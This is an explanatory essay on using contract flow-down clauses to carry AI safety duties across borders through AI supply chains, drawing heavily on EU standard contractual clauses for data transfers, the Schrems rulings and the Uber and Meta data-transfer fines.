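# Carrying AI safety obligations across borders by contract

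## What is contractual flow-down, and who is in an AI supply chain?

An AI safety obligation is a duty to do something that makes harm from an AI system less likely, such as testing a model before release or telling customers about a serious failure. Parliaments can impose such duties on the firms they govern, but many firms that build AI are outside any given parliament's jurisdiction. Companies and governments therefore also use contracts to extend safety duties abroad. They usually do this with a flow-down clause, which requires a party to impose the same duty on its own suppliers, subcontractors or customers.

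Regulators turn to contracts mainly because the alternatives work badly on foreign firms. A German supervisor can inspect and fine a German bank, but it cannot inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and collecting a fine there would probably take the help of local courts. Some laws do claim force abroad. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, mention EU data protection law, the EU AI Act (then still a draft) and California's Consumer Privacy Act, but they regard enforcement across borders as a significant unsolved problem. They also describe firms moving data labelling or data centres to countries with lighter rules. A treaty could in principle commit states to enforce a common standard, but states have to negotiate, sign and ratify it while providers keep releasing new models. A contract needs only two parties to sign, and it binds a foreign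 company because the company agreed to it.

Buyers have a more selfish motive, because the law at home often holds them responsible for tools whose workings they cannot see. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation places the whole risk of failure on the organisation that uses the AI, although many of the risks begin with the firms that built it. That organisation will want promises from those firms.

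### How a flow-down clause works

Suppose firm A hires firm B, and B hires firm C to do part of the work. A wants everyone who does any of the work to keep a log of it, so A's contract with B requires B to keep a log and to put the same requirement in B's contract with C. If C then hires firm D, the clause can require C to do the same.

A cannot bind C directly because they have no contract. Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only its parties, and only they can enforce it. If C loses the log, A cannot sue C under a contract that A never signed. A has to sue B, and B has to sue C, so a missing contract anywhere in the chain stops the claim. There are exceptions, such as when a contract names a third-party beneficiary, a person outside it who may enforce some of its terms. The EU's standard contractual clauses for sending personal data abroad do this.

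Flow-down has long been used in construction and government purchasing. An article on JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' commentary, explains that in US federal contracting the government holds only the prime contractor, the firm it contracts with directly, responsible for breaches by subcontractors. A prime contractor that forgot to pass on a clause therefore bears the risk of its subcontractor's breach. Construction contracts tend to pass on all obligations at once. Taft's *Recent Ohio Court Ruling Supports Broad Interpretation of Construction Flow-Down Provisions* describes a dispute in which each subcontractor owed the contractor all the obligations that the contractor owed the owner under the main contract. The Ohio appeals court accepted that such provisions are enforceable, and treated the deciding question as whether the subcontract's wording incorporated enough of the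 main contract.

Sometimes a statute makes flow-down compulsory. *Controller and processor*, a chapter of the UK's data protection regulation, covers firms that handle personal data on another organisation's behalf. If such a firm brings in a second firm, it must impose the same data protection obligations on that firm, and it stays fully liable to its own client if the second firm fails to meet them. Without that liability, the first firm could copy the obligations into the second firm's contract and never check that they were met.

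### The firms in the chain

An AI supply chain is the set of firms that together produce a working AI system. Compute vendors sell or rent the chips, data centres and cloud services on which models run. A model provider trains a model and supplies it to others. An integrator builds a product on someone else's model, and a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, uses that product in its own activity. The user is the person who works with the product. Reed and colleagues add the recipient, who is affected by the AI's decision but had no part in producing it.

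One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, rents out cloud capacity, trains models and sells applications.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how these firms connect. Its authors used a language model to read more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and extracted every reported case of one organisation supplying, funding or partnering with another. After cleaning, the network held 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. The paper has no breakdown by country, but the firms it names as typical of each link give a fair idea. Nvidia and AMD, which design chips, are American. TSMC, which manufactures them, is Taiwanese, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC needs, is Dutch. The three big cloud companies are American. Among the model providers it gives as examples, OpenAI,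 Anthropic and Meta are American, Google DeepMind has an American parent, and Mistral is French. China has its own cluster of DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Integrators and deployers can be anywhere.

A firm can also run its model outside its home country. OpenAI and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, are partners in a data centre cluster called Stargate UAE. Access can cross a border through an intermediary too. In one entry in the dataset, ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

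The best-connected tenth of the 3,677 companies in the network hold 80% of all ties. The figure is 85.5% for compute and hardware, 84.6% for models and 71.1% for data. Cen and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the companies' squared shares of all ties. Its inverse, 1/HHI, gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. That number is about 18 for compute and hardware, where 740 companies are active, and about 28 for models, where 1,204 are.

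These numbers count publicly reported ties, so they omit private contracts and don't directly measure sales. The searches started from 36 large model providers and ran in English from San Francisco, so famous American firms are probably overrepresented. Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration has risen since 2022, but the evidence is mixed. The top tenth's share has trended upward, but so has 1/HHI, which indicates falling concentration.

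Concentration in the AI supply chain both helps and hinders the spread of safety duties by contract. Nvidia has 1,817 organisations within two steps downstream of it and Google has 1,773, so promises from a handful of companies would cover a great deal of the world's AI. But those companies have little need to promise anything. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, a customer depends on a large provider far more than the provider depends on any one customer, and providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it terms. The main contractor on a building site can impose duties on a smaller firm that wants the work, whereas a deployer who wants safety testing has to push the duty *up* the chain, to a company many times its size. Restrictions on what customers may do with a model are easier to impose because they pass down the chain, from provider to customer.

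### A German bank buys a credit tool

Suppose a German bank buys a tool that scores loan applicants. A French integrator built the tool, which calls a US provider's model for each application. The provider runs the model in a data centre in the Gulf that a local company operates. Three contracts connect these four firms: the bank's with the integrator, the integrator's with the provider, and the provider's with the data centre operator. The loan applicant deals only with the bank.

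Suppose the bank's contract requires notice of any security breach within 72 hours, and the clause flows down word for word. If intruders get into the Gulf data centre, the operator has 72 hours to tell the provider, the provider has 72 hours to tell the integrator, and the integrator has 72 hours to tell the bank. Even if everyone complies, the news can take nine days to reach the bank. Copying the same terms down a chain does not always give the first buyer the same protection, so a careful drafter would shorten the deadline at each step away from the bank.

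In a variant of the case, the integrator drops the US provider and uses a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. The French firm runs it on its own servers. This removes the provider's contract and the Gulf data centre, and the licence that came with the download now links the integrator to the Chinese developer. The developer may not know the integrator exists, so it is unlikely to warn the integrator of a fault. But the integrator now holds the model, so it can test it, log what it does, keep the version fixed and switch it off without needing a promise from anyone abroad. It may also take on new legal duties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that a firm that trains such a model further can become a provider in its own right under the Act, and that the threshold for this is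 still unclear.

### The accountability horizon

The German bank knows its French supplier and may know which US model the tool calls, but it is much less likely to know about the data centre or the contractors who labelled the training data. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may be unable to find out about anything further. It also has incomplete information about the firms it can see. The provider does not know how the bank will use the scores, and the bank does not know how the provider trained and tested the model. Assessing the risk properly takes both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody has both.

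The chain also keeps changing. In 2023, researchers could write that OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, but the newer mapping shows it also serving its models through Google Cloud. A buyer that listed OpenAI's suppliers in 2023 would now have an outdated list.

System prompts, the standing instructions a firm gives a language model before any user types anything, are one example. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, describes how each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt but see only that one. The bank could be using a model that three firms have instructed and be unable to read what two of them wrote. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and can hand parts of them to other agents, make this problem worse. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), chains of agents that start further agents grow faster than any single firm can trace them.

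Because of privity, a firm can bind only the next firm in the supply chain, and it can see only one step along the chain, perhaps two. Flow-down clauses are meant to carry obligations further, but they don't help a firm see further unless they also require each firm to report what it knows. Reed and colleagues note that, in theory, the deployer could contract with the integrator for information and the integrator could require it from the provider. In practice, they argue, confidentiality will limit what firms hand over, and the party asking has to know what to ask for.

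The second obstacle looks harder to overcome than the first. Companies in many industries share secrets under confidentiality terms, and a bank with enough money at stake could probably get some documents that way. But a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when one firm's model is combined with another firm's software and a third firm's data. Contract terms cannot get a risk disclosed if no firm in the chain knows about it.

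A buyer may also prefer not to monitor closely. Reed and colleagues note that thorough monitoring produces evidence a regulator can later use against the firm, while minimal monitoring leaves room to plead ignorance.

### What duties a contract might carry

Eight duties come up most often in talk of AI safety by contract. In the bank's case they would fall on different firms:

| Duty | What the clause demands | Who has to act |
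|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Test the model for dangerous or unfair behaviour and share the results | US provider; French integrator for the finished tool |
| Security of model weights | Protect the trained parameters from theft | US provider and Gulf operator |
| Incident notice | Report breaches and serious failures by a deadline | All three suppliers |
| Notice of model changes | Warn customers before altering or replacing the model | US provider, then French integrator |
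| Use restrictions | Keep the model out of listed uses | French integrator and German bank |
| Logging | Keep records of what the system did | French integrator and German bank |
| Access for auditors | Let the customer or an outside auditor inspect | All three suppliers |
| Shutdown or withdrawal | Stop the system, or pull a faulty version | German bank for its own use; US provider for the model |

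The bank can largely manage some of these by itself. It can keep its own logs and stop using the tool, and Teichmann lists both among the duties that the EU AI Act gives to deployers of high-risk systems. But evaluation and weight security happen inside the provider's business, so the bank would ordinarily have to rely on self-attestation, meaning the provider's own statement that it complies.

Even notice of model changes, which seems the mildest request in the table, conflicts with the provider's usual terms. Cobbe and colleagues found providers reserving the right to change, withdraw or cancel their services at will. An integrator that has accepted such terms cannot honestly promise the bank thirty days' warning of a new model, because the provider has not promised the integrator any warning.

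The Chinese open-weight model avoids that problem because the version on the integrator's servers changes only when the integrator changes it. Anyone can download the weights, so protecting them from theft is pointless. Withdrawal is only partly possible, since the integrator can shut down its own copy but the developer cannot recall copies that other people have made.

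## How do standard contractual clauses carry data protection law abroad?

The most thoroughly tested attempt to carry legal duties abroad by contract is in data protection. Since 2001 the European Commission has published standard contractual clauses (SCCs), contract text for transferring personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A European company signs the text with the foreign company that will receive the data, and the foreign company takes on duties that resemble those of European law. The current version is an annex to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021).

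### Why a foreign company signs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans organisations from sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA) unless they meet one of its conditions. Signing standard contractual clauses with the recipient is one way to do this. A Dutch company that wants an Indian firm to run its payroll must therefore get the firm to sign the clauses or find another legal route. If it can do neither, it must keep the data in the EEA.

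The easiest route for sending personal data abroad is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects the data well enough for free transfer. Exporters then need no extra safeguards. The country's protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's, matching it in substance but not necessarily in form. A decision can also cover a territory, an international organisation or a single sector within a country (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*). The list of approved countries grows slowly. In November 2026 McGrath and Kassait, the EU and Kenyan data protection commissioners, reported progress towards mutual adequacy, which would be the first such arrangement between the EU and an African country (*Joint press statement*, 2026).

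For other destinations, Article 46 of the GDPR requires the exporter to provide "appropriate safeguards", and the people whose data it sends must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. SCCs are one such safeguard. A corporate group can instead write binding internal rules and have regulators approve them, and two companies can draft their own contract and have a regulator approve it. Certification is another option, but according to InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026), it existed only in theory until April 2026. The GDPR also has narrow exceptions, such as when a person explicitly consents.

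SCCs became the usual way to send data abroad because nobody has to approve them case by case. The European Commission's Q&A page, *New Standard Contractual Clauses*, cites a 2019 industry survey in which 88% of respondents named SCCs as their top transfer method. According to InfoLawGroup, most transfers not covered by an adequacy decision still rely on them.

### One text in four versions

The duties depend on what each company does with the data. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. The 2021 clauses combine general terms with four modules, and the companies pick the module that fits their roles.

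| Module | Exporter | Importer | The Commission's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | Controller | A Swedish travel agency sends guests' details to a hotel chain's booking centre |
| 2 | Controller | Processor | A Dutch company sends staff data to a provider of human resources services in India |
| 3 | Processor | Sub-processor | A Polish laboratory, working for a German hospital, sends data to an Indonesian institute |
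| 4 | Processor | Its own controller | A Luxembourg cloud company returns customer data to its Moroccan client |

Module 4 imposes by far the lightest obligations, because the data goes back to the company that hired the European processor. The rest of this section mostly concerns the other three modules.

The companies may choose among the clauses' modules and options, fill in blanks and annexes, and add terms that increase protection. If they change anything else, the result counts as a custom contract and needs a regulator's approval. They can place the clauses inside a larger commercial agreement, but under Clause 5 the clauses override any conflicting terms. For example, the clauses require notice of a data breach "without undue delay", and the European Commission says the companies may add that this means 72 hours at most. They may not add a general exclusion of liability, because that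 would contradict the clauses' liability terms.

A commercial agreement may not cap what the companies owe each other for breaking the standard contractual clauses. Data Protection Report's *Points to note on the European Commission's Questions and Answers* (2022), a law-firm commentary, called this position controversial and predicted that exporters would use it heavily in negotiations. Caps are common in technology contracts, but a small customer can refuse one on this liability by pointing to the official text.

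### What the importer promises

Clause 8 contains most of the data protection duties. The importer may use the data only for the purposes listed in an annex, must keep it secure and must report breaches. At the end of the contract, a processor must delete the data or send it back. In the same clause, the exporter promises that it has used reasonable efforts to find out whether the importer can do all this.

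An importer that acts as a processor must also let the exporter audit it, either at reasonable intervals or when something suggests that it is breaking the terms. The exporter can do the audit itself or send an independent auditor, and the audit can include a visit to the importer's premises. The exporter may take the importer's certificates into account when it decides whether to audit. An importer that acts as a controller, under Module 1, must document what it does and show the documents to a regulator on request, but the exporter has no right to audit it.

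Clause 9, the flow-down clause, requires a processor to get the customer's permission before bringing in another firm, called a sub-processor. The customer can approve each firm separately, or give general permission for a list of firms and keep a right to object when the list changes. As under the UK regulation, the processor must then pass on its duties by contract and answer for the sub-processor's failures. It must also provide a copy of the contract on request, although it may black out business secrets.

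Clause 3 deals with privity by making third-party beneficiaries of the people whose data the companies transfer, which gives them rights against both companies. EAPIL's *Standard Contractual Clauses and Private International Law* (2022) describes the result as a triangular relationship. Clause 12 entitles these people to compensation when a breach of their rights harms them. Under Modules 2 and 3, it also makes the exporter liable to them for damage that the importer or its sub-processor causes. The exporter can then reclaim the importer's share.

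Under Clause 3, individuals cannot enforce the audit terms, so if an exporter never audits anyone, its customers and staff cannot use the contract to make it start. But they can enforce the exporter's duty to suspend transfers when the importer breaks the terms, which is a stronger right than most people have under a contract they are not party to.

The last group of promises settles which regulators, laws and courts apply. Under Clause 13, the importer submits to the regulator responsible for the exporter and agrees to answer its questions, accept its audits and comply with its measures. Clause 17 requires the companies to choose the law of an EU country that recognises rights for third-party beneficiaries, and Clause 18 sends disputes to the courts of an EU country. An individual can also sue in the EU country where they live. Under Module 4, the companies can instead choose any country's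 courts and any law that recognises third-party rights.

### When foreign law gets in the way

Even a willing importer may be unable to keep its promises, because its own government can order it to hand over data. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this problem in its 2020 Schrems II judgment, and the Commission wrote the consequences into Clauses 14 and 15.

Clause 14 makes both companies warrant that they have no reason to believe the destination's laws and practices will stop the importer from complying. They must support this with a transfer impact assessment, a written judgment of the destination's law and practice that also covers the type of data, the kind of recipient, the length of the processing chain and any planned onward transfers. A company can count its own record of receiving no government requests, but only if other objective evidence supports the conclusion. The companies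 keep the assessment and show it to the regulator if asked, but no outside body reviews it before the data leaves.

Under Clause 15, the importer must tell the exporter, and where possible the individual, when an authority demands data or when it learns that an authority has taken data directly. The importer must also check whether the demand is lawful under local law, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to think it isn't, and hand over as little as the law permits.

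Some governments forbid companies to reveal official demands for data. The importer must then try to get the prohibition lifted and, if local law allows, supply general figures on requests. Even if it can say nothing about the request, Clause 16 still requires it to tell the exporter if it cannot comply with the clauses "for whatever reason". The European Commission explains that an importer can give this notice without any details of government access. The exporter then knows that something is wrong and can act on it. This relies on the importer being willing to send a message its own government might not like.

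Once the exporter knows that the importer has broken the clauses or cannot comply with them, it must suspend the transfer. If the importer does not comply within a reasonable time, and at most a month, the exporter may end the part of the contract that covers personal data. It may also do so if the importer commits a substantial or persistent breach or ignores a binding decision by a court or regulator. The importer must then return or delete the data and certify any deletion. If local law forbids deletion, the importer must continue to protect the data it keeps.

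### Payroll records in three countries

The Dutch company's Indian provider might want to store the payroll records with a hosting company in Vietnam. The employer is the controller, the provider is its processor, and the host would be a sub-processor.

The employer and the provider have already signed Module 2 and assessed Indian law. Before the records go to the host in Vietnam, the provider needs the employer's permission, and the assessment must also cover Vietnamese law. The provider can bind the host with a separate contract, or the host can join the original clauses under Module 3 by filling in the annexes and signing, if all the existing parties agree. The Commission calls this second option the docking clause.

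The host takes on the duties covering purpose limits, security, deletion, breach notice and government requests. The employer keeps the right to give instructions, which the provider passes on to the host. Under Module 3, the employer can also have the provider audit the host, and the provider must share the results. The host also needs the employer's permission to hire a firm of its own. The employer can therefore keep some control two or three steps down the chain.

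If intruders steal the records from the host, Module 3 requires the host to notify the provider and also, where appropriate and feasible, the employer. The employer can then warn its staff and the regulator without waiting for the provider to pass the message on. The German bank would have had to wait while each firm told the next.

If the theft resulted from a breach of the clauses and harmed an employee, these are the possible claims, assuming the host signed a separate contract:

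| Who sues | The Dutch employer | The Indian provider | The Vietnamese host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes, including for damage the other two cause | Yes, including for damage the host causes | Yes, because its contract must give employees that right |
| Dutch employer | n/a | Yes | No, unless the host joins the original clauses |
| Indian provider | Yes, for the employer's own breaches | n/a | Yes |

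The employee would probably sue the employer. A Dutch court can hear the case, the employer has assets in the Netherlands, and the employee does not have to prove which of the three firms was careless. The employer then has the harder task of recovering the money from India, a burden the clauses put on the company that chose to send the data there.

The employer also has a remedy if the provider goes bankrupt or disappears. Clause 9 requires the provider's contract with the host to let the employer terminate that contract and order the host to erase or return the records. Without this term, the doctrine of privity would prevent the employer from doing so, because it is not a party to the contract.

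Data received under standard contractual clauses could be transferred onward under other model clauses. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, welcomed the European Commission's decision to accept two more sets for this purpose, one from the Council of Europe and the other from the Ibero-American Data Protection Network.

### Companies that cannot use the clauses

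The GDPR applies directly to some companies outside Europe, mainly those that offer goods or services to people in the EEA or monitor their behaviour there. The 2021 clauses cannot be used to send data to these companies if the GDPR already covers what they will do with it. The Commission gives the example of a travel agency in Thailand that sells holidays to Europeans. The agency can use the clauses to pass guests' details to a local hotel, but a Spanish tour operator has no standard clauses for sending customers' details to the agency for the same business.

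The European Commission reasons that, for importers already subject to the GDPR, the standard contractual clauses would duplicate the regulation's duties and in places depart from them. In May 2022 it said it was developing a separate set for these importers. Data Protection Report pointed out at the time that exporters had no guidance on what to do in the meantime. In June 2026, five years after the main clauses appeared, the Commission still described the separate set as in development.

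This gap affected Uber. Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and Uber Technologies in San Francisco jointly controlled European drivers' data, and the GDPR applied to the American company directly. In August 2021 the two companies stopped using SCCs for the data. Uber argued that the transfer rules did not apply because the recipient was already under the GDPR. According to Linklaters' *The Dutch Data Protection Authority has imposed a 290 million fine*, the data included location, payment details, identity documents, and criminal and medical records, and the transfers went on for more than two years.

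The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which supervises Uber because the company has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024) records that the AP fined the two Uber companies €290 million on 22 July 2024. According to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, this was the highest fine the AP had ever imposed. The AP acknowledged in *AP fines Uber 290 million euros for transferring drivers' data to US* (2024) that Uber had ended the violation by the time of the fine. Uber had joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, an adequacy decision for American companies that sign up to its principles. Uber said it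 would object to the fine.

Uber had a point, because the Commission had told companies in its position not to use the standard clauses and had offered no replacement. But Uber could still have used binding corporate rules or a contract approved by a regulator, or kept the data in Europe. Under a default ban, the lack of a convenient contract is a reason not to send the data. The fine also suggests that regulators do not accept direct legal duties as a substitute for a transfer safeguard. A statute that formally applies in San Francisco does not by itself oblige anyone there to warn the Dutch company about a government demand, or oblige the Dutch company to stop sending data.

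### Model clauses elsewhere

Several governments have copied or adapted the European approach. The United Kingdom and Switzerland accept the EU text with limited changes. New Zealand, Argentina and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have their own clauses. The ASEAN clauses are voluntary and give companies more freedom to adapt the wording.

Like the European clauses, China's standard contract, in force since June 2023, has a fixed text, lets individuals enforce parts of it as third-party beneficiaries, and requires the exporter to assess the risks of the transfer, including the law of the destination. But Chinese law governs the contract, and the exporter must file the signed contract and its assessment with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of the contract taking effect, whereas European exporters don't have to file anything.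 Only exporters below certain volumes of data can use the Chinese contract. Larger exporters and operators of critical infrastructure need a government security assessment before the data can leave.

### Where the force comes from

Much of the wording in SCCs is ordinary for private contracts, in which companies have long promised each other security, audits and notice of breaches. SCCs differ mostly in five features of their text and the law around them.

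The default ban on transfers matters most, because it gives the importer a reason to sign. A European company that asks a foreign cloud provider to sign SCCs can point out that the sale requires them and that all its European competitors must ask for the same. The provider can still choose the options that suit it, such as general permission for sub-processors. A deployer has no such requirement to point to when it asks a large AI company for a safety promise.

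Mandatory text limits how far a strong importer can negotiate the duties down. It also spares small exporters the cost of drafting and lets a regulator know what a contract contains before reading it. The drawback is rigidity, as the wait for the missing set of clauses has shown.

Rights for outsiders help when both companies would rather keep quiet. An exporter that depends on its supplier may not want to sue it, but an employee or a campaign group may. The Uber case started with a complaint from drivers. These rights only help people who find out that something has gone wrong.

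The regulator's power over the exporter makes up for its limited power abroad. An Indian provider's promise to obey the Dutch regulator may be difficult to enforce in India, but the regulator can fine the Dutch company that exports the data or order it to stop sending data, as Ireland's regulator ordered TikTok to do in 2025.

The duty to stop gives the importer a reason to keep the other terms, since an importer that cannot keep its promises is supposed to lose the data and the business that comes with it. It is also the term that self-interest is most likely to undermine. The exporter has to interrupt a service it is paying for and may depend on, often because of a warning from the importer, which will lose the customer by giving it.

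## Why could contracts not protect data from foreign governments?

Governments can override the promises in standard contractual clauses, because a company cannot cite its contract as a reason to disobey its own country's law. The EU's highest court dealt with this problem in two cases that arose from one man's complaint about Facebook.

### Safe Harbour and the first Schrems case

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from large internet companies. That month Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to Ireland's data protection commissioner. European users had contracts with Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which sent some or all of their data to servers in the United States. Schrems asked the commissioner to stop the transfers because American law and practice did not protect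 the data from surveillance.

Facebook had joined Safe Harbour, which the European Commission had approved in an adequacy decision in 2000. American companies joined by promising the US Department of Commerce in writing that they would follow a set of privacy principles. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had done so. Like a contract between an exporter and an importer, Safe Harbour relied on companies' promises, and American law overrode those promises where the two conflicted. The Department of Commerce explained in an annex that companies had to obey conflicting legal obligations, "whether in the safe harbour or not".

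The commissioner rejected the complaint because Schrems had no evidence that the NSA had looked at his data, and because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union. He won there in *Schrems* (2015), which lawyers call Schrems I.

The Court held that a regulator must examine such a complaint even when an adequacy decision exists, although only the Court can strike the decision down. It also introduced the test of essential equivalence and held that a country's safeguards must work in practice. The Court accepted that a country could rely on self-certification if breaches were effectively detected and punished. The Commission's own review had found that a significant number of certified companies did not fully comply.

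Safe Harbour did not bind the American authorities, so it could not have protected Europeans' data from them even if every company had complied. Companies had to disregard the principles "without limitation" whenever they conflicted with national security, public interest or law enforcement requirements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that enforced the companies' promises, could deal only with commercial disputes. Europeans had no way to see, correct or erase what the surveillance programmes had collected about them.

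The Court annulled the decision because the Commission had never properly found that the United States ensured adequate protection. It did not rule that American law was inadequate. But it held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy, an objection that any finding of adequacy would have to overcome.

### Schrems II

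Facebook and other companies then switched to standard contractual clauses, according to *Cross-Border Transfers of Personal Data After Schrems II* by Corrales Compagnucci, Aboy and Minssen. In December 2015 Schrems amended his complaint to challenge the clauses too. Meanwhile the EU and the United States replaced Safe Harbour with the Privacy Shield, which came into use in 2016. Companies still certified themselves, but Europeans could now complain about surveillance to an ombudsperson in the US State Department.

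In the second judgment, *Case C-311/18* (Schrems II, 16 July 2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide whether EU law applied, since the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. It held that this rule applies only to the member states, so the GDPR covers data that one company sends to another for commercial purposes, even if a foreign intelligence agency may later read it.

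The Court then held that people whose data is transferred under standard contractual clauses must get the same "essentially equivalent" protection as under an adequacy decision. An exporter therefore has to consider both the contract and the destination country's law on government access. The contract may be enough in a country that keeps its agencies within proper limits. Elsewhere it may not be, because it cannot bind authorities that never signed it. Under the doctrine of privity, an exporter cannot enforce a privacy clause against the NSA, just as a bank cannot sue its supplier's supplier.

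The Irish court had asked whether this weakness made the clauses invalid, and the Court ruled that it did not. The Commission wrote a single text for all countries, so the text could not contain a judgment on each country's law. The GDPR also does not require the standard text to supply every safeguard. It was enough that the clauses came with a working mechanism to stop transfers when the importer broke its promises or could not keep them.

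The Court found that mechanism in the duties of the companies and regulators. Before sending data, the exporter must check, with the importer's help, whether the destination's law allows the importer to comply with the contract. If it does not, the exporter must add its own protection, and if it cannot add enough, it must stop the transfer. If the exporter continues anyway, the regulator must suspend or ban the transfer. The 2010 clauses then in force gave the exporter a right to suspend, which the Court read as a duty. Clauses 14 and 15 of the 2021 text now set out these steps.

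An importer can obey an official demand and still comply with the clauses if the law behind it goes no further than a democratic society needs, for example to protect national security or public safety. Obeying a more intrusive law breaches the clauses, even though the importer's own country gives it no choice.

The Court next applied the same standard to the United States. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies obtain foreigners' communications from US service providers. A special court approves surveillance programmes based on annual certifications, but does not check whether the agencies have properly targeted individuals. The Court of Justice found that section 702 neither limits this power nor gives non-Americans any guarantees. It also examined Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that lets agencies intercept data on its way to the United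 States without a judge's review. The Court concluded that surveillance under both went beyond what was strictly necessary.

Europeans also had no effective way to complain. Neither legal basis gave them rights they could enforce in court against the American authorities. The ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no particular protection against dismissal and, as far as the Commission's decision showed, no power to give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The Court struck down the Privacy Shield with immediate effect.

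Standard contractual clauses therefore survived, but they were not enough on their own for a company transferring data to America. The company had to assess American law in light of what the Court had just found, and it needed an extra safeguard that would protect the data despite that law.

### Where encryption helps

The Court did not say what the extra safeguards could be, which Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues regretted. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) tried to fill the gap with a draft in November 2020 and a final version in June 2021, the EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021). It asks exporters to take six steps:

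1. Map every transfer, including onward transfers.
2. Identify the legal route each one uses.
3. Assess the destination's law and practice.
4. Add supplementary measures if the assessment shows a gap.
5. Complete any formalities that the measures require.
6. Check again at suitable intervals.

Supplementary measures can be contractual, organisational or technical. Extra contract terms can help, for example by having an importer list the surveillance laws that apply to it or promise to use a particular kind of encryption. But the Board accepts that no contract term can override a law that obliges the importer to disclose data. Technical measures are instead meant to leave the authorities with nothing useful to take. The Board considered seven situations and thought that technical measures could work in five of them, under strict conditions.

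| Situation | What protects the data |
|---|---|
| 1. A foreign host stores backups | The exporter encrypts the files first and keeps the keys in the EEA or a country with equivalent protection |
| 2. A foreign team analyses data for research | The exporter replaces identifying details and alone holds the information that links them to people |
| 3. Agencies can tap data on its way to the importer | Strong encryption covers the connection and, if needed, the content from end to end |
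| 4. The recipient is, for example, a doctor or lawyer | Local law exempts the recipient from disclosure, and only the recipient and exporter (or someone the exporter trusts) can decrypt the data |
| 5. Several processors in different countries share the work | Each gets a fragment that identifies nobody, and their governments do not pool the fragments |
| 6. A cloud provider or other processor must read the data | The Board found no effective technical measure |
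| 7. A business partner or sister company abroad must read the data | The Board found no effective technical measure |

In the backup case, the encryption must hold for as long as the data needs to stay secret, because an agency could copy the files now and decrypt them when computers improve. The Board also notes that an American company subject to section 702 may have to hand over its encryption keys along with the data. Encryption by a cloud provider that keeps the keys therefore doesn't protect customers' files from the US government, though it does protect them from thieves.

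noyb, a campaign group that Schrems founded, gave a legal reason why taking the keys away should work. As it understands American surveillance law, the authorities can demand only data in a company's "possession, custody or control". It also warned that some countries may treat such a technical block as a deliberate attempt to undermine their laws. If a country bans the encryption that the exporter needs, the Board's advice is not to send the data there.

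The last two situations cover a great deal of ordinary business. Bitkom (2020), a German digital industry association, objected that under the draft most services from non-European providers would fall into them. In both, the importer needs readable data, and encrypting the data in transit and in storage does not help if the importer holds the keys. The Board wrote that it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for these cases, although it left open that new technology might allow some processing of data that the processor cannot read.

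The Dutch company's host in Vietnam could store encrypted payroll backups if the company kept the keys in the Netherlands, but its Indian provider has to read the salaries to work out the pay. If the company concluded that Indian authorities could in practice reach the data and that their powers went too far, it would have no technical fix. The German bank's credit tool has the same problem, because a model normally has to process a loan applicant's details in readable form to score them, wherever the data centre is.

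Under the final version of the recommendations, an exporter may still send data to a country whose surveillance law falls short, without extra measures, if it can show in writing that it has no reason to believe the authorities will apply the law to its data and its importer. The draft had warned exporters not to rely on how likely the authorities were to access the data. A law firm's summary on JD Supra described the change as a move to a risk-based approach, but one that demands thorough analysis and several sources of evidence.

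### The Facebook decision

Meta, Facebook's parent company, was the most important test of these rules. It had adopted the 2021 clauses, including their promises about government demands, and added its own supplementary measures.

On 22 May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2023) announced its finding that Meta's Irish company had broken the GDPR by continuing to transfer Facebook data after Schrems II. The regulator, quoted in BetaNews' *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine* (2023), said the arrangements for these transfers "did not address the risks" to users' fundamental rights and freedoms. The decision covers only Facebook, not Instagram or WhatsApp.

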